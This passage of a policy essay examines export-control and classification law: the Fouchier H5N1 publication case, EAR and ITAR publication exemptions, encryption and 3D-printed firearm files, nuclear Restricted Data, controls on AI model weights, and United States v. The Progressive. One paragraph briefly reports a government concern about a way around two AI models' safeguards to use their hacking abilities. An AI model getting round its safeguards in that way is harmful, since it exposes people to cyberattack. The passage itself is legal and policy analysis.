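A Dutch court had to apply this definition after a dispute over research on H5N1 bird flu. In September 2011, Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam announced that his team had produced a form of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets. Researchers use ferrets to study human influenza, so the result suggested that the virus might be able to spread between people. Fouchier wanted to publish in the American journal *Science*.

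American officials asked an expert panel, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, to review Fouchier's paper and a similar one by another team. In December 2011, the board recommended publishing them without certain details. In March 2012, it recommended publishing the revised papers, though a third of its members still objected to Fouchier's. The board had no legal authority to control publication, as *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* points out.

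The Dutch government wanted to assess the paper for itself. According to slides posted by UNODA (2021), the United Nations' disarmament office, officials saw an export license as the only legal means of doing so. H5N1 was on the European Union's control list, which also covers related technology, and sending the manuscript to the United States would take it outside the Union. Publishing without a license could have brought up to six years in prison or a fine of €78,000. Fouchier applied under protest on April 24, 2012, and received the license three days later. *Science* published the paper in June.

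The Erasmus Medical Center then challenged the requirement in court. Its lawyers argued that the team had done basic scientific research because it wanted to understand how bird flu might come to spread among mammals. They also said the information was in the public domain because the methods were already known. The government answered that the project's overall aim might be fundamental but its individual experiments had practical objectives, and that known methods can produce new results.

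The district court in Haarlem ruled for the government on September 20, 2013. It held that producing an airborne virus was a practical goal and that the team's choices had led to new results. It took *Science*'s willingness to publish the results as a sign of their novelty. Because the regulation was meant to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction, the court read its exemptions narrowly. According to CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* (2013), the court added that scientists could not decide for themselves whether their work was basic. The court acknowledged that licensing could delay science but gave more weight to preventing proliferation.

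In June 2015 the appeals court in Amsterdam annulled the district court's ruling. It found that the medical center had no legal interest in the case because it had received an unconditional license, so the district court should never have heard the dispute. Enemark (2017), in *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations*, notes that the appeals court did not decide whether the research was basic or applied. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch researcher on biosecurity policy, said in an interview for Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) that a scientist who wants a court to settle the question should refuse to apply for a license, or sue if denied one. Few scientists are likely to try this, given the penalties.

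The district court's reasoning still shows what happens when an exemption depends on purpose. Almost any experiment has a practical goal if one looks at a small enough part of it, such as growing a cell or building an instrument, and a fundamental goal if one asks why the scientists did it. The definition does not specify whether to look at the whole project or its parts, and each side chose the level that suited it. Van der Bruggen observed that Fouchier himself sometimes called the work fundamental and at other times said it was meant to prevent bird flu or find vaccines.

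The burden of the government's approach would depend on how many papers need a license. The European Society for Virology estimated that Dutch scientists alone published about 100 manuscripts a year with information on listed pathogens. Fouchier told CIDRAP News that the figure for the whole European Union was in the hundreds. He added that the ruling would not affect his planned work on H7N9, another bird flu virus, because that virus was not on the list. The purpose test applies only to listed items, so it does not address dangers that are not on the list.

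Enemark points out that licensing also limited the government to approving publication in full or refusing it, with no way to direct the findings to the flu researchers and health officials who needed them. He proposes a permit for "targeted export" to named recipients. This might have suited the H5N1 findings, but someone would have to choose the recipients, and scientists left off the list could not check the work.

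### What an openness test costs

The American exemption would have settled Fouchier's case much faster. If his team had been free to publish and had accepted no restrictions, its results would not have been subject to the EAR, however dangerous they were. Officials who thought the paper should stay secret would have had to consider classifying it. That may not have been possible for a Dutch laboratory's work, and it would have kept the findings from most of the people working on flu vaccines.

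Because the test does not depend on how dangerous the information is, it can also discourage caution. If American authors agree to remove a hazardous passage from a paper and keep it to themselves, their decision to restrict it can make the passage subject to the EAR under section 734.8. It would have been exempt if published. *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits*, a paper about research on horsepox, a relative of smallpox, lists this among the drawbacks of withholding research. It argues that if the H5N1 details had been withheld, American export controls would have kept them from health officials abroad. Authors who want to share a sensitive result with a few foreign colleagues may therefore find it legally simpler to publish it.

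Burns (2012), in a blog on export law, asked whether a few researchers could turn sensitive material into fundamental research just by deciding to publish it. Under the EAR they largely can, provided they are free to publish and the material came out of their own research. Burns thought the government should instead stop applying export controls to information and classify what was truly sensitive. This is close to the policy of NSDD-189 and has the same weakness, which is that the government has to recognize the danger early, when the results of research are hard to predict. Van der Bruggen said that Fouchier's team was surprised when its experiment succeeded, so a review before the grant might not have led to classification.

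Despite these drawbacks, the openness test is predictable and easy to apply. A university can use it on thousands of projects without hiring an expert in each field, and researchers usually know before they start whether their work is exempt. A purpose test is much less predictable and not much better at identifying dangerous research, since research driven by curiosity can produce hazardous results and most practical research is harmless.

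The evidence for accepting the risk is old and concerns Soviet weapons programs. The Corson panel found no critical losses through open science, but those programs had their own laboratories and needed know-how more than papers. The finding is weaker evidence about a small group that wants to misuse a published biological method. Such a group would still need practical skills, but it might depend on the paper more than a Soviet design bureau did.

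Both exemptions would be hard to build into a pretraining filter. Openness depends on contracts and on what the researchers were free to do, which a classifier cannot determine from the text. Authors often state their purpose, but a filter that relied on those statements would let through a hazardous method whose authors described it as a contribution to basic knowledge.

### Restrictions on collaborators

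Recent American restrictions on fundamental research mostly concern the people and institutions involved. According to the Association of American Universities, the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 bars the Defense Department from funding universities that conduct fundamental research with certain foreign institutions on a government list. The act for 2026 extended the limits on such collaborations. COGR reports that in May 2025 the department issued a new chart for deciding when a fundamental research proposal needs measures to reduce its security risks. In January 2026 the department, now called the Department of War, announced a Fundamental Research Security Initiative against foreign influence and theft of intellectual property (*The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research*).

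These restrictions can coexist with NSDD-189 partly because the clause that worried critics in 1985 makes an exception for "applicable U.S. Statutes". Acts of Congress are such statutes, so Congress can attach conditions to open research without classifying it. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* describes the question for Congress as whether, and in what ways, the risks of an open research system may outweigh its benefits.

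The restrictions address the Corson panel's concern about know-how more directly than its gray-area agreements did, because they can prevent a collaboration. But the panel proposed limits only for a few technologies that met four criteria. A rule based on a partner's identity can block harmless joint research in oceanography or astronomy without restricting a hazardous paper by an entirely American team.

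Australia has recently adopted an openness test. Its Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act 2024 made it an offense to supply certain controlled technology to many foreign persons inside Australia without a permit, much like the American rule on deemed exports. The criminal penalties took effect in March 2025. The Act exempts fundamental research from this offense. The exemption includes applied research if the researchers intend to disclose the results publicly or would ordinarily publish them, and no security or defense restrictions on disclosure apply. Australia's control list already contained the Wassenaar exemption for basic scientific research, but that exemption would not have protected most applied work at Australian universities.

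## Handling information that is already public

The comparison of six jet engine documents left out whether anyone had published them. Under the export rules, publication usually matters more than how general or detailed a document is. If the fighter blade's manufacturing drawings had lawfully appeared in a trade magazine, anyone could mail the magazine abroad. The unpublished seminar notes would help a rival much less, but they could still need a license under the ITAR. So it makes sense for an export officer to check first whether information is public, because the wording about principles and details matters only if it isn't.

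### What counts as published

Section 734.7 of the EAR, in eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, treats unclassified technology or software as published when it "has been made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". With two exceptions, for encryption software and firearm files, published information is not subject to the EAR at all. The ITAR's term is "public domain", which here has nothing to do with copyright. The definition, which Stony Brook University's *Publicly Available* reproduces, covers published information that is generally accessible through any of several listed channels. The two lists differ in places:

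| How the information becomes public | EAR | ITAR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open library | Published | Public domain |
| Subscription that anyone can buy | Published | Public domain |
| Open conference | Published, wherever it takes place | Public domain if it takes place in the United States |
| Posting on an open website | Published | Not listed by name; public release "in any form" needs approval |
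| Manuscript sent to a journal | Published, if the author intends it to become public on acceptance | Not listed, though the research exemption may apply |

Suppose a doctoral thesis gives the exact composition and heat treatment of a turbine blade alloy, and the university puts a copy on open library shelves. Both definitions cover the thesis, even if nobody has ever borrowed it. A foreign student can read it and take a copy home. If the university instead locks the thesis away for two years at a sponsor's request, the thesis is unpublished during that time, even though the alloy is just as useful to a rival. The sponsor's restriction may also disqualify the work as fundamental research.

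Only the contents of a published thesis are exempt from export controls. If a student asks the author why one step keeps failing, the author's answer may include know-how she never published. Under the ITAR, the help itself can also need approval. Section 124.1 applies to defense services even when all the information used is in the public domain, so an American engineer who uses only library books to help a foreign factory build missiles needs approval.

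### Whether publication needs approval

One of the ITAR's channels covers unlimited distribution in any form, but only "after approval by the cognizant U.S. government department or agency", as NASA's *ITAR DEFINITIONS* quotes it. The entries for bookstores, libraries and subscriptions contain no such condition. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether a person who holds unclassified technical data may publish it without asking for approval.

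The State Department said in a February 1980 newsletter that publishing data within the United States did not require approval, but it later became stricter. According to Export Law Blog, the department once maintained that pictures on the internet were not in the public domain because the definition did not mention the internet, though the blog pointed out that public libraries have internet terminals.

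In June 2015 the Department proposed adding internet posting to the list. The proposal would also have excluded from the public domain any technical data released without government authorization, which the Department described as making an existing requirement explicit. Anyone who knew that data had been released this way would also have needed permission to pass it on. The Department has not adopted the proposal, and the old wording remains in force.

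In 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas company, posted files for making a mostly plastic pistol on a 3D printer. The State Department asked the company to take them down while officials decided whether they were technical data. The company sued in 2015, arguing that requiring government approval before publication was a prior restraint on speech. In 2016 a federal appeals court refused to block the requirement while the case continued, but did not decide whether it was constitutional.

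The Department's reading prevents an evasion. Without it, an engineer could leave a missile drawing in a public library and then legally mail a copy to a foreign factory. But the reading fits the text poorly, because the drafters attached the approval condition to only one channel. The reading would also require authors to get the government's permission for some books. The EAR avoids the problem because section 734.7 does not require approval, so publishing technology generally frees it from the EAR.

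### A book and a disk

In February 1994 the engineer Philip Karn asked the State Department about *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier with printed source code for encryption programs. The Department replied that the book was in the public domain. Karn then asked about a disk containing the same source code, and the Department ruled that the disk was a defense article. It explained that each program on the disk was in its own file, which a user could easily compile into working software.

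Karn sued and lost. In March 1996 Judge Charles Richey assumed that source code was protected speech but held that the government was not restricting the disk because of the ideas it expressed. Officials believed that code on machine-readable media would help foreign intelligence services encrypt their messages, and Richey accepted that as a sufficient reason for the restriction.

At the end of 1996, control of civilian encryption moved to the Commerce Department, which put the same distinction into the EAR. The regulations covered electronic copies of encryption source code but not printed books of it. Daniel Bernstein, who had already won a ruling against the State Department's rules, challenged the new rules. In August 1997 Judge Patel rejected the distinction and held them unconstitutional as well.

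A Ninth Circuit panel upheld her decision in May 1999 because cryptographers use source code to express ideas to one another, but said it was not treating all software as speech. The court then withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. In January 2000, before any rehearing, the Commerce Department relaxed its rules and let people post most encryption source code online if they notified the government. The courts therefore never settled whether the government may control code on a disk but not the same code in a printed book.

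The distinction between printed and electronic source code depended on how much work it took to turn printed code into a working program, and that work proved manageable. In 1997, volunteers in Europe scanned the printed source code of PGP, a popular encryption program, and rebuilt the software without anyone exporting a disk.

### Firearm files that are ready to run

The EAR's rule on firearm files also depends on form, but it is narrower. Under section 734.7(c), a file stays under the EAR after someone posts it online if it is for producing a firearm, or a firearm's frame or receiver (the part that holds the firing mechanism), and is "ready for insertion" into a 3D printer, a computer-controlled machine tool or similar equipment. According to International Trade Insights' *After 9th Circuit Mandate BIS Formally Assumes Jurisdiction over 3D Printed Firearms* (2021), the Bureau of Industry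 and Security treats posting such a file as releasing it to every country, so the person posting it needs a license first.

The Commerce Department wrote the rule in 2020, when it took over export controls on many firearms from the State Department. A court order kept the files under the ITAR until May 26, 2021, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2021).

A published gunsmithing manual is exempt, even if a skilled machinist could make the same receiver from its drawings. Using the manual takes skill in machining metal, whereas someone with the file mainly needs the machine. This difference in skill is a better reason for treating the two differently than the government had in Karn's case, where someone could have recreated the disk by typing in the book's text. Wellerstein's contrast between bomb plans and computer viruses rests on a similar difference.

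The rule does not specify how much conversion a file can need and still count as "ready", yet a design file that ordinary software can convert in a minute is almost as useful as the converted version. The license requirement also does nothing about copies that people have already downloaded.

### Why nuclear secrets stay secret after a leak

Under nuclear law, by contrast, leaked Restricted Data remains classified. The Department of Energy's rule does require a senior official to examine whether to declassify information after a "sufficiently authoritative or credible" disclosure. Also, the Director of Classification may not classify new information in an already declassified subject if it has spread widely in the open literature. But in both cases an official decides, whereas an author can take information out of the EAR by publishing it.

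The rule also forbids people with access to nuclear secrets from confirming or expanding on the accuracy or classification status of anything in the open literature that is, or that they suspect is, Restricted Data. The Department reasons that a comment can do more damage than the publication did, by confirming where the secret is, that it is classified or that it is correct.

Confirming a published value can reveal new information. Suppose the open literature contains eight different values for some quantity, and an outsider has no reason to prefer any of them. Testing each one would take months. If a cleared physicist remarks that the third value is right, the outsider can skip the other seven. The remark provides three bits of information because it picks one of eight equally likely possibilities (2³ = 8), even though the number was already in print. Denying a wrong value also helps, because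 it leaves only seven to test.

Silence protects secrets only if experts apply it consistently. If they corrected every false claim and declined to comment only on the true ones, a reporter could learn the secret from their refusals. The policy therefore covers suspected secrets as well as known ones, and it bars experts from correcting false claims that sound dangerous. As a result, errors stay in circulation, and the people who know most about a nuclear question often can't take part in public debate about it.

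Quoting public information can cause the same problem as commenting on it. A cleared engineer who copies a magazine passage into a report must submit the report for review if the passage might be classified. Readers could reasonably assume that a weapons laboratory's report would not repeat a wrong figure, so they could take the quotation as confirmation. The restrictions on commenting and quoting apply only to people with access to classified information, but the Atomic Energy Act's ban on communicating Restricted Data also covers people without it. The government invoked that ban against the magazine *The Progressive* in 1979.

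### Published text in a training corpus

Most of the text in a pretraining corpus counts as published under section 734.7, so under the EAR a developer may collect it, train on it and let foreign users read it when a model repeats it. The narrow exceptions are classified information, certain encryption software and machine-ready firearm files. The result is mostly the same under the ITAR. But if the State Department is right about prior approval, some technical data on open websites is still controlled, and a developer can't tell from a web page whether its author had permission.

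Restricted Data remains classified even after it appears on the open web, so a developer's corpus could contain some without the developer knowing. The developer can't easily find out, because the detailed classification guides are not public and cleared experts are not allowed to comment. A government list of web pages to remove would confirm which pages were accurate or classified. A government-built filter would leak the same information more slowly if outsiders could submit passages and see which ones it flagged.

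### Model weights since 2025

The export rules might also treat a finished model's weights as controlled technology. In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which added model weights to the Commerce Control List. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the new entry, 4E091, covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. The Bureau used computation as a rough measure of a model's capability. Exporting such weights to any country required a license, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States and certain allied countries.

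The AI diffusion rule defined a closed-weight model as one whose weights "are not published", according to *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rulemaking* (2025), so a developer could avoid the control by releasing the weights to everyone. Closed models were also exempt if they were less powerful than the best open ones, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Each stronger open model would therefore have exempted more closed ones, much as the ITAR's exclusion for commonly taught principles grows when colleges teach something new.

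The control never had any practical effect. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration told officials not to enforce the rule, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it 18 months later, on November 19, 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that this removed the entry for weights. The same rule tightened controls on data centers that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China and other arms-embargoed countries, so the Bureau still restricts the means of training a powerful model.

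The Commerce Department can impose export controls on a single company. On June 12, 2026, it sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter followed concerns about a way to get around the models' safeguards and use their hacking abilities. Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that the Department exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos requirement on June 26 and lifted the restrictions on both models on June 30.

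The letter's legal basis was doubtful. In three advisory opinions that Mayer Brown cites, the Department had treated remote access to software as outside export controls if the user received no technology or source code. Mayer Brown also notes that a pending bill in Congress would give the Department power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a prompt does not release the model's technology to the user, who sees only the answer and never the weights. The government could reply that a rival can train its own model on enough answers, a technique called distillation. The essay argues that this reply would probably fail, because people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the EAR does not treat giving a foreigner the finished program in the United States as a deemed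 export.

The essay also suggests that section 734.7 gave Anthropic a "plausible out" because many people were already using the software. This argument seems weaker, because Anthropic had offered the public a service without publishing the weights that run it, and section 734.7 exempts only what people can obtain and pass on. The exemption would fit the models' answers better. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada challenged the letter in court on June 23, but the Department's reversal a week later may leave the judge with nothing to decide.

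### Openly released models

Openly released weights fit section 734.7 much better, because anyone can download them and pass them on. Other federal policy has also favored them. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the government's voluntary safety review of new frontier models exempts American open-weight models. In December 2026 the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to such models, according to *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026).

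Exempting published information is awkward if the purpose is to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, because the exemption covers releases that nobody can reverse. A company can withdraw a hosted model, as Anthropic did within hours, but developers lose control of weights once they publish them, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. The exemption made more sense for books, which a reader still has to understand, than for a model that can answer questions.

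Congress or the Commerce Department could write an exception for weights like the one for firearm files, since weights are also ready to run. The exception would probably face a challenge like Bernstein's. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but still recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system. The Ninth Circuit panel's 1999 reasoning would not help developers much, because it relied on programmers reading source code to learn from each other, which people don't do with weights.

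### Training on controlled data

A company might also train a model on unpublished controlled material, such as a defense contractor's design manuals. Section 734.7 does not mention training, so the company would have to rely on the ordinary definitions of an export.

If a company trains a model on computers in the United States and only Americans can see the manuals, it has not sent anything abroad or shown it to a foreign person. Storing the manuals on a foreign server, or giving a foreign engineer access to the training files, could be an export whether or not the company is building a model.

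The rules are less clear when foreigners use the finished model. If the model's output to a foreign user includes a controlled passage from a manual, the company has probably released that passage, just as an employee would by reading it aloud. If the model could produce the passage but never has, the company can cite the Bureau's position, described in Harvard Law Review, that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release. That argument would be weaker if the company gave a foreign customer the weights, because the customer could then search for the passage without the company's safeguards.

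If the company published the weights, each set of rules could treat them differently. Under the EAR, the company could argue that it had also published whatever a user can extract from them, since it was already free to publish its own civil manuals. Under the ITAR, the State Department could object that nobody had approved the release. If the manuals contained Restricted Data, the weights themselves might be secret, as Zhang and Henderson suggest, even if many people had downloaded them.

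## Secrets made of public facts, and ideas that are themselves secret

A rule that leaves general principles public and controls technical details works badly in two situations. In one, several harmless facts together reveal a secret, so a reviewer who checks them one at a time will miss it. In the other, the secret is itself a general idea, and a rival would benefit from learning it even without measurements or drawings.

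### Association and compilation

Section 1045.130 of the Department of Energy's rule distinguishes two ways of combining facts. It gives part of the work to derivative classifiers, trained reviewers who apply existing classification guidance but may not make new policy.

| | Association | Compilation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What someone combines | Two or more different facts | A large number of items, often similar ones |
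| Why the result can be secret | Together the facts make a classified statement | The selection, arrangement or completeness of the items adds value |
| Who may classify it | A derivative classifier | A derivative classifier if a classification guide covers it; otherwise the Director of Classification |
| Marks on separate paragraphs | If used, each associated part carries the level of the whole statement | Never used |

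Suppose a toy company wants to keep its next product secret. Its newsletter mentions that Project Heron will go on sale in May, and a supplier's invoice lists 10,000 bicycle bells for Project Heron. Neither document reveals much alone, but anyone who has both can guess that the company will soon sell bicycles. This is an association, and a reviewer who knows the secret will spot it easily.

The same company has 200 shops, and each puts a notice in its window when a toy sells out. One notice doesn't help a competitor. A complete list of the notices from three years, sorted by date, is a compilation, and it might show that one factory falls behind every autumn. No two notices reveal this secret, and it is hard to say how many would.

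*Classification of Associations of Information*, a chapter of Quist's treatise, gives real examples of associations. An ordinary part from a catalog can't be classified, but the fact that someone shipped it to a contractor whose only product is a secret subsystem may be. Experts visiting Manhattan Project sites often traveled under assumed names because their specialties would have revealed what the sites were working on. In another case, someone other than the author published a document because it would have been classified under the author's name. The text was the same either way, so it would have been impossible to tell from the text alone whether the document was classified.

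Computers can help find classified associations if someone specifies what to look for. The Department's Y-12 complex developed software called Ferret to search documents for classified facts and associations. According to Mason, Ferret needed a collection of rules and implications as well as individual facts.

### Can a list of public items be secret?

In *Classification of Compilations of Information*, Quist thinks officials should not classify a compilation of unclassified items unless the compiler has added something of substance. He starts from the "keystone principle", found in several Department of Energy guides, which forbids officials to divide classified information into parts that are all unclassified. If they cut up a secret drawing like a jigsaw puzzle, at least one piece has to stay secret. So when unclassified items together reveal a secret, Quist concludes that officials probably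 misjudged one of the items and should now classify it. Classifying only the compilation would achieve little because a rival could collect the same items and compile them.

He adds that an unclassified item does no damage by definition, so any number of them together do none. This argument is weaker because it assumes that damage adds up item by item, which supporters of classifying compilations deny. Together, the toy shop notices reveal something that none of them reveals even in part.

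Quist does accept that a compiler can add a secret through expert judgment, for example by picking out the reliable figures from a mass of published ones. He also considers an exception for lists that take great effort to compile, and mentions the Manhattan Project's 15 person-years as a possible measure. He rejects that exception because clerical work requires no knowledge of the subject. His case is stronger now that computers can do much of this work easily.

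Rules based on completeness are also hard to apply. Quist cites a hypothetical guide under which the location of one missile silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are secret. The guide doesn't specify whether a list of 23 silos, or of 499, is secret. A derivative classifier who picked a number would be making policy without authority. Part 1045 avoids some of this problem by sending compilations that no guide covers to the Director, but if a guide referred to a "substantially complete" list, the reviewer would still have to guess how many items that meant.

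American courts have usually accepted the government's view of compilations, though not always. Quist discusses four cases, all brought by people who wanted the government to release documents:

- In 1976 a district court ordered the Defense Department to release the unclassified titles in an index of research reports, although the Department believed that the whole list revealed research trends.
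- In 1978 another district court let the National Security Council withhold a list of its study titles, including the unclassified ones. The list was in chronological order, which could have shown foreign analysts how the White House reacted to events. The court left open a later request for a scrambled list.
- In 1982 an appeals court let the Army withhold ratings of its 168 major combat units, even though an Army regulation had described a single unit's ratings as unclassified. The lower court had pointed out that people could request the ratings one at a time.
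- In 1987 an appeals court accepted that a compilation could be classified, but wanted to know how many of the entries were already in a catalog available at public libraries.

After refusing the request for the combat ratings, the Army changed its regulation to classify each unit's rating. This is the remedy under the keystone principle, and it closed the gap the lower court had noticed.

In all four cases the government already held the documents. None of the decisions prevented a private person from combining facts he had found himself. In 1979 the government asked a court to prevent someone from doing so.

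### *United States v. The Progressive*

Howard Morland was a freelance writer and former Air Force pilot who opposed nuclear weapons. He wrote an article for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The Kirkus review of his later book about the case lists his sources as encyclopedias, basic college physics textbooks, technical articles, interviews with scientists and government-approved tours of weapons plants.

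On February 27, 1979, the magazine sent the Department of Energy a copy and asked it to verify the technical content. Officials decided that a significant portion was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. *The H Bomb Case* reports that Erwin Knoll, the editor, told them he was "incredulous" that a writer with Morland's limited background could have uncovered such an important secret so easily. The magazine turned down the offer of help. The government sued on March 8, and a federal judge, Robert Warren, temporarily blocked publication the next day.

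In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, the government's broadest claim was that it could censor information from public sources if somebody had "drawn together, synthesized and collated" it into something that threatened immediate and irreparable harm (Judge Warren's opinion, 1979). It also claimed, more narrowly, that the article contained a core of information nobody had ever published. Hans Bethe, whose own hydrogen bomb article the AEC had cut in 1950, supported the narrower claim in a sworn statement.

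The defense replied that any diligent person could find the material and that other countries already had it or could get it. The defense also argued that the government could not censor the press in peacetime on the basis of conjectured harm. The editors also thought the article would serve the public by showing that nuclear secrecy was ineffective.

Warren sided with the government, relying on both of its claims. He found concepts in the article that he could not find in public sources. He also gave weight to Morland's skill in recognizing which facts were relevant and asking the right questions. Building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many capable scientists, so he did not consider the article a do-it-yourself guide. But he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid "blind alleys". To show how long a simple oversight can last, he cited an error by French physicists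 in the late 1930s that no other nuclear physicist noticed for about a year.

Warren then compared the two mistakes he could make. Wrongly blocking publication would seriously infringe freedom of the press, but a later court could correct that. Wrongly allowing it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all." This comparison leaves out probability. Warren had found only that the article might speed up another country's program, and several more uncertain steps would have to follow before annihilation. If the worst conceivable outcome were enough to justify blocking publication, the government would win almost any case about hydrogen bombs.

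Before issuing the injunction on March 26, Warren offered to appoint five mediators, including weapons scientists and journalists. The magazine's lawyer answered that its editors would not compromise their First Amendment rights, according to Press' *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* (1979). As far as Warren knew, the injunction was the first of its kind in American history.

Goodale (1979), a press lawyer and *New York Times* executive, criticized the government's theory in *'Born Classified'* a few days before the ruling. He pointed out that every invention combines facts that are already public, so if a new combination was enough, the government could claim any invention in the atomic field. That objection works well against the government's broad claim but not against the narrower one, because an unpublished concept is more than a new arrangement of public facts. Despite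 his criticism, Goodale thought it might be wiser not to press the case to a final decision, because he expected the courts to be unsympathetic.

The secret then came out elsewhere. MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc* describes a letter to Senator John Glenn in which physicists at Argonne National Laboratory cited published sources. The Department of Energy classified the letter, but seven newspapers printed it. When the magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, he answered in a classified opinion that the defendants could not read. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, then described the secret in a letter to another senator, and a newspaper published that letter too. The government then gave up, and the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) records that the appeal was dismissed on October 1. The magazine ran the article in November.

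Hansen's letter gave the government a reason to drop the case, since an injunction against one magazine could no longer protect the secret. Dropping it also avoided a possible defeat on appeal. As a result, no higher court decided whether the government may forbid a person to publish his own conclusions from open sources, or whether the ban on "communicating" Restricted Data covers publishing it in a magazine, as Warren held and Goodale disputed. Warren's ruling does not establish that a combination of public concepts is enough on its own to justify an injunction, because he also relied on unpublished ones.

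The government has since shown more restraint in at least one similar dispute. In 2015, Department of Energy reviewers objected to parts of a memoir by Kenneth Ford, a physicist who had worked on the hydrogen bomb. History News Network reports that they did not try to force changes to the text or interfere with its publication.

### Fusion research and the Rudakov lectures

The government wanted to remove mostly concepts from Morland's article. A similar idea was already causing trouble in energy research. Researchers in inertial confinement fusion try to get energy from small fuel pellets by compressing them with lasers or particle beams. Some of the physics also applies to hydrogen bombs, so the American government classified parts of the field, including a general idea about how to achieve the compression.

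In 1976 Leonid Rudakov, a physicist at the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, visited American laboratories and discussed this idea in open lectures. Some listeners with security clearances already knew it, but they could not tell him so or discuss it with colleagues who had no clearance. The American government kept the idea classified after he went home.

In the following decade, researchers in Japan and West Germany published work on the same approach, while American researchers still had to keep much of theirs secret. In December 1993, 17 years after Rudakov's visit, the Department of Energy declassified most of its inertial fusion research as part of an openness initiative by Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary.

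Keeping the idea secret for so long made some sense as a way to avoid revealing an association. *Classification of Associations of Information* explains that the United States sometimes keeps information classified after another nation has published it, because a release by an American weapons program would show other countries that the information has a military use. A Soviet lecture on fusion energy did not reveal that use. But the Soviet Union was the main rival, and its scientists evidently knew the idea. The secrecy could only have worked against countries that had read the foreign papers and missed their military significance, and it kept American fusion researchers from publishing.

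The current rule, Part 1045, is still less explicit about inertial fusion than about magnetic confinement, the other main approach, which holds hot fuel in a magnetic field. It presumes that magnetic confinement technology is unclassified, but its list of open subjects does not mention inertial confinement.

### When the secret is that something works

Sometimes the most valuable information is that something can be done. In another chapter, *Information-Disclosure Risks and Benefits*, Quist quotes the Corson report's remark that "the most important fact about a technology is probably its very existence". Once one country has succeeded, others can invest in the same technology without worrying that it is impossible.

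The fact that a technology works is very hard to keep secret once anyone uses it. The bombing of Hiroshima showed every physicist that an atomic bomb would work, and the physicists in the Nth Country Experiment benefited from knowing this. The Corson panel's remark can therefore support openness as well as secrecy. If the main secret was that a technology exists, and everyone now knows that it does, withholding the details may achieve less than officials expect.

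The hydrogen bomb suggests that the remark goes too far. The United States exploded its first one in the early 1950s, so other governments had long known it was possible when Warren noted in 1979 that only five countries had one. Many others had not tried, and some had promised by treaty not to, so the number doesn't show how hard the remaining problems were. But Warren was concerned that a country that already knew some approach worked would learn from the article which one did.

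*Information-Disclosure Risks and Benefits* includes an estimate of what that second kind of knowledge is worth. The United States spent about $10 million developing a warhead for use against hardened structures, and an adversary who knew the successful technical approach could reportedly have developed one for about $2 million. A speaker at a conference for classification specialists gave the estimate and had no way to test it.

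### Whether generality is the wrong test

Generality is a useful test because most technical work lies in the details. A reader who learns only the principle of a jet engine still has to do nearly all the work of building one. The test fails when the hardest part is choosing an approach, because then a sentence or two can save years of failed attempts. Such ideas seem uncommon, although outsiders can't count them while the detailed classification guides remain secret. Their apparent rarity is a reason to keep the general rule and list the exceptions.

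The nuclear rule presumes that "functional descriptions" of nuclear explosives are secret, as well as detailed designs, so an account of how a weapon works can be secret even if it contains no numbers. The drafters had to use a broad phrase because a public list of the sensitive ideas would reveal them. But the phrase also covers descriptions that are old, well known or too vague to help anyone.

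Such exceptions also need an end date or a regular review. The fusion idea may have deserved secrecy when only American weapons scientists knew it. After a Soviet physicist explained it to American audiences, someone should have had to justify keeping it secret, and that should have become harder as the Japanese and German papers appeared.

Combinations don't count against generality in the same way. The newsletter and the invoice in the toy company example are both trivial, and a better measure of how technical each one is would not reveal the problem. A guide can list a sensitive association, such as the link between a project and its supplier, and reviewers can look for it. A compilation is harder to specify in advance. If all the items are already public, classifying the list only stops the government from publishing it, and others can still assemble it. To protect the secret, officials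 would have had to control one of the items before its release.

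## Writing classification guides and reviewing documents

Most people who mark nuclear documents as secret look up the subject in a classification guide. The guide's writers have already applied the Atomic Energy Act's "undue risk" test to that topic, so the people marking documents never have to. According to Quist, the Department of Energy had about 50 headquarters guides and about 800 local ones in the mid-1990s, which together covered thousands of topics.

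Even when a guide is not itself classified, the Department limits it to people who need it for their work. An extract from an imaginary guide for a uranium enrichment plant might look like this:

| Topic | Status |
| --- | --- |
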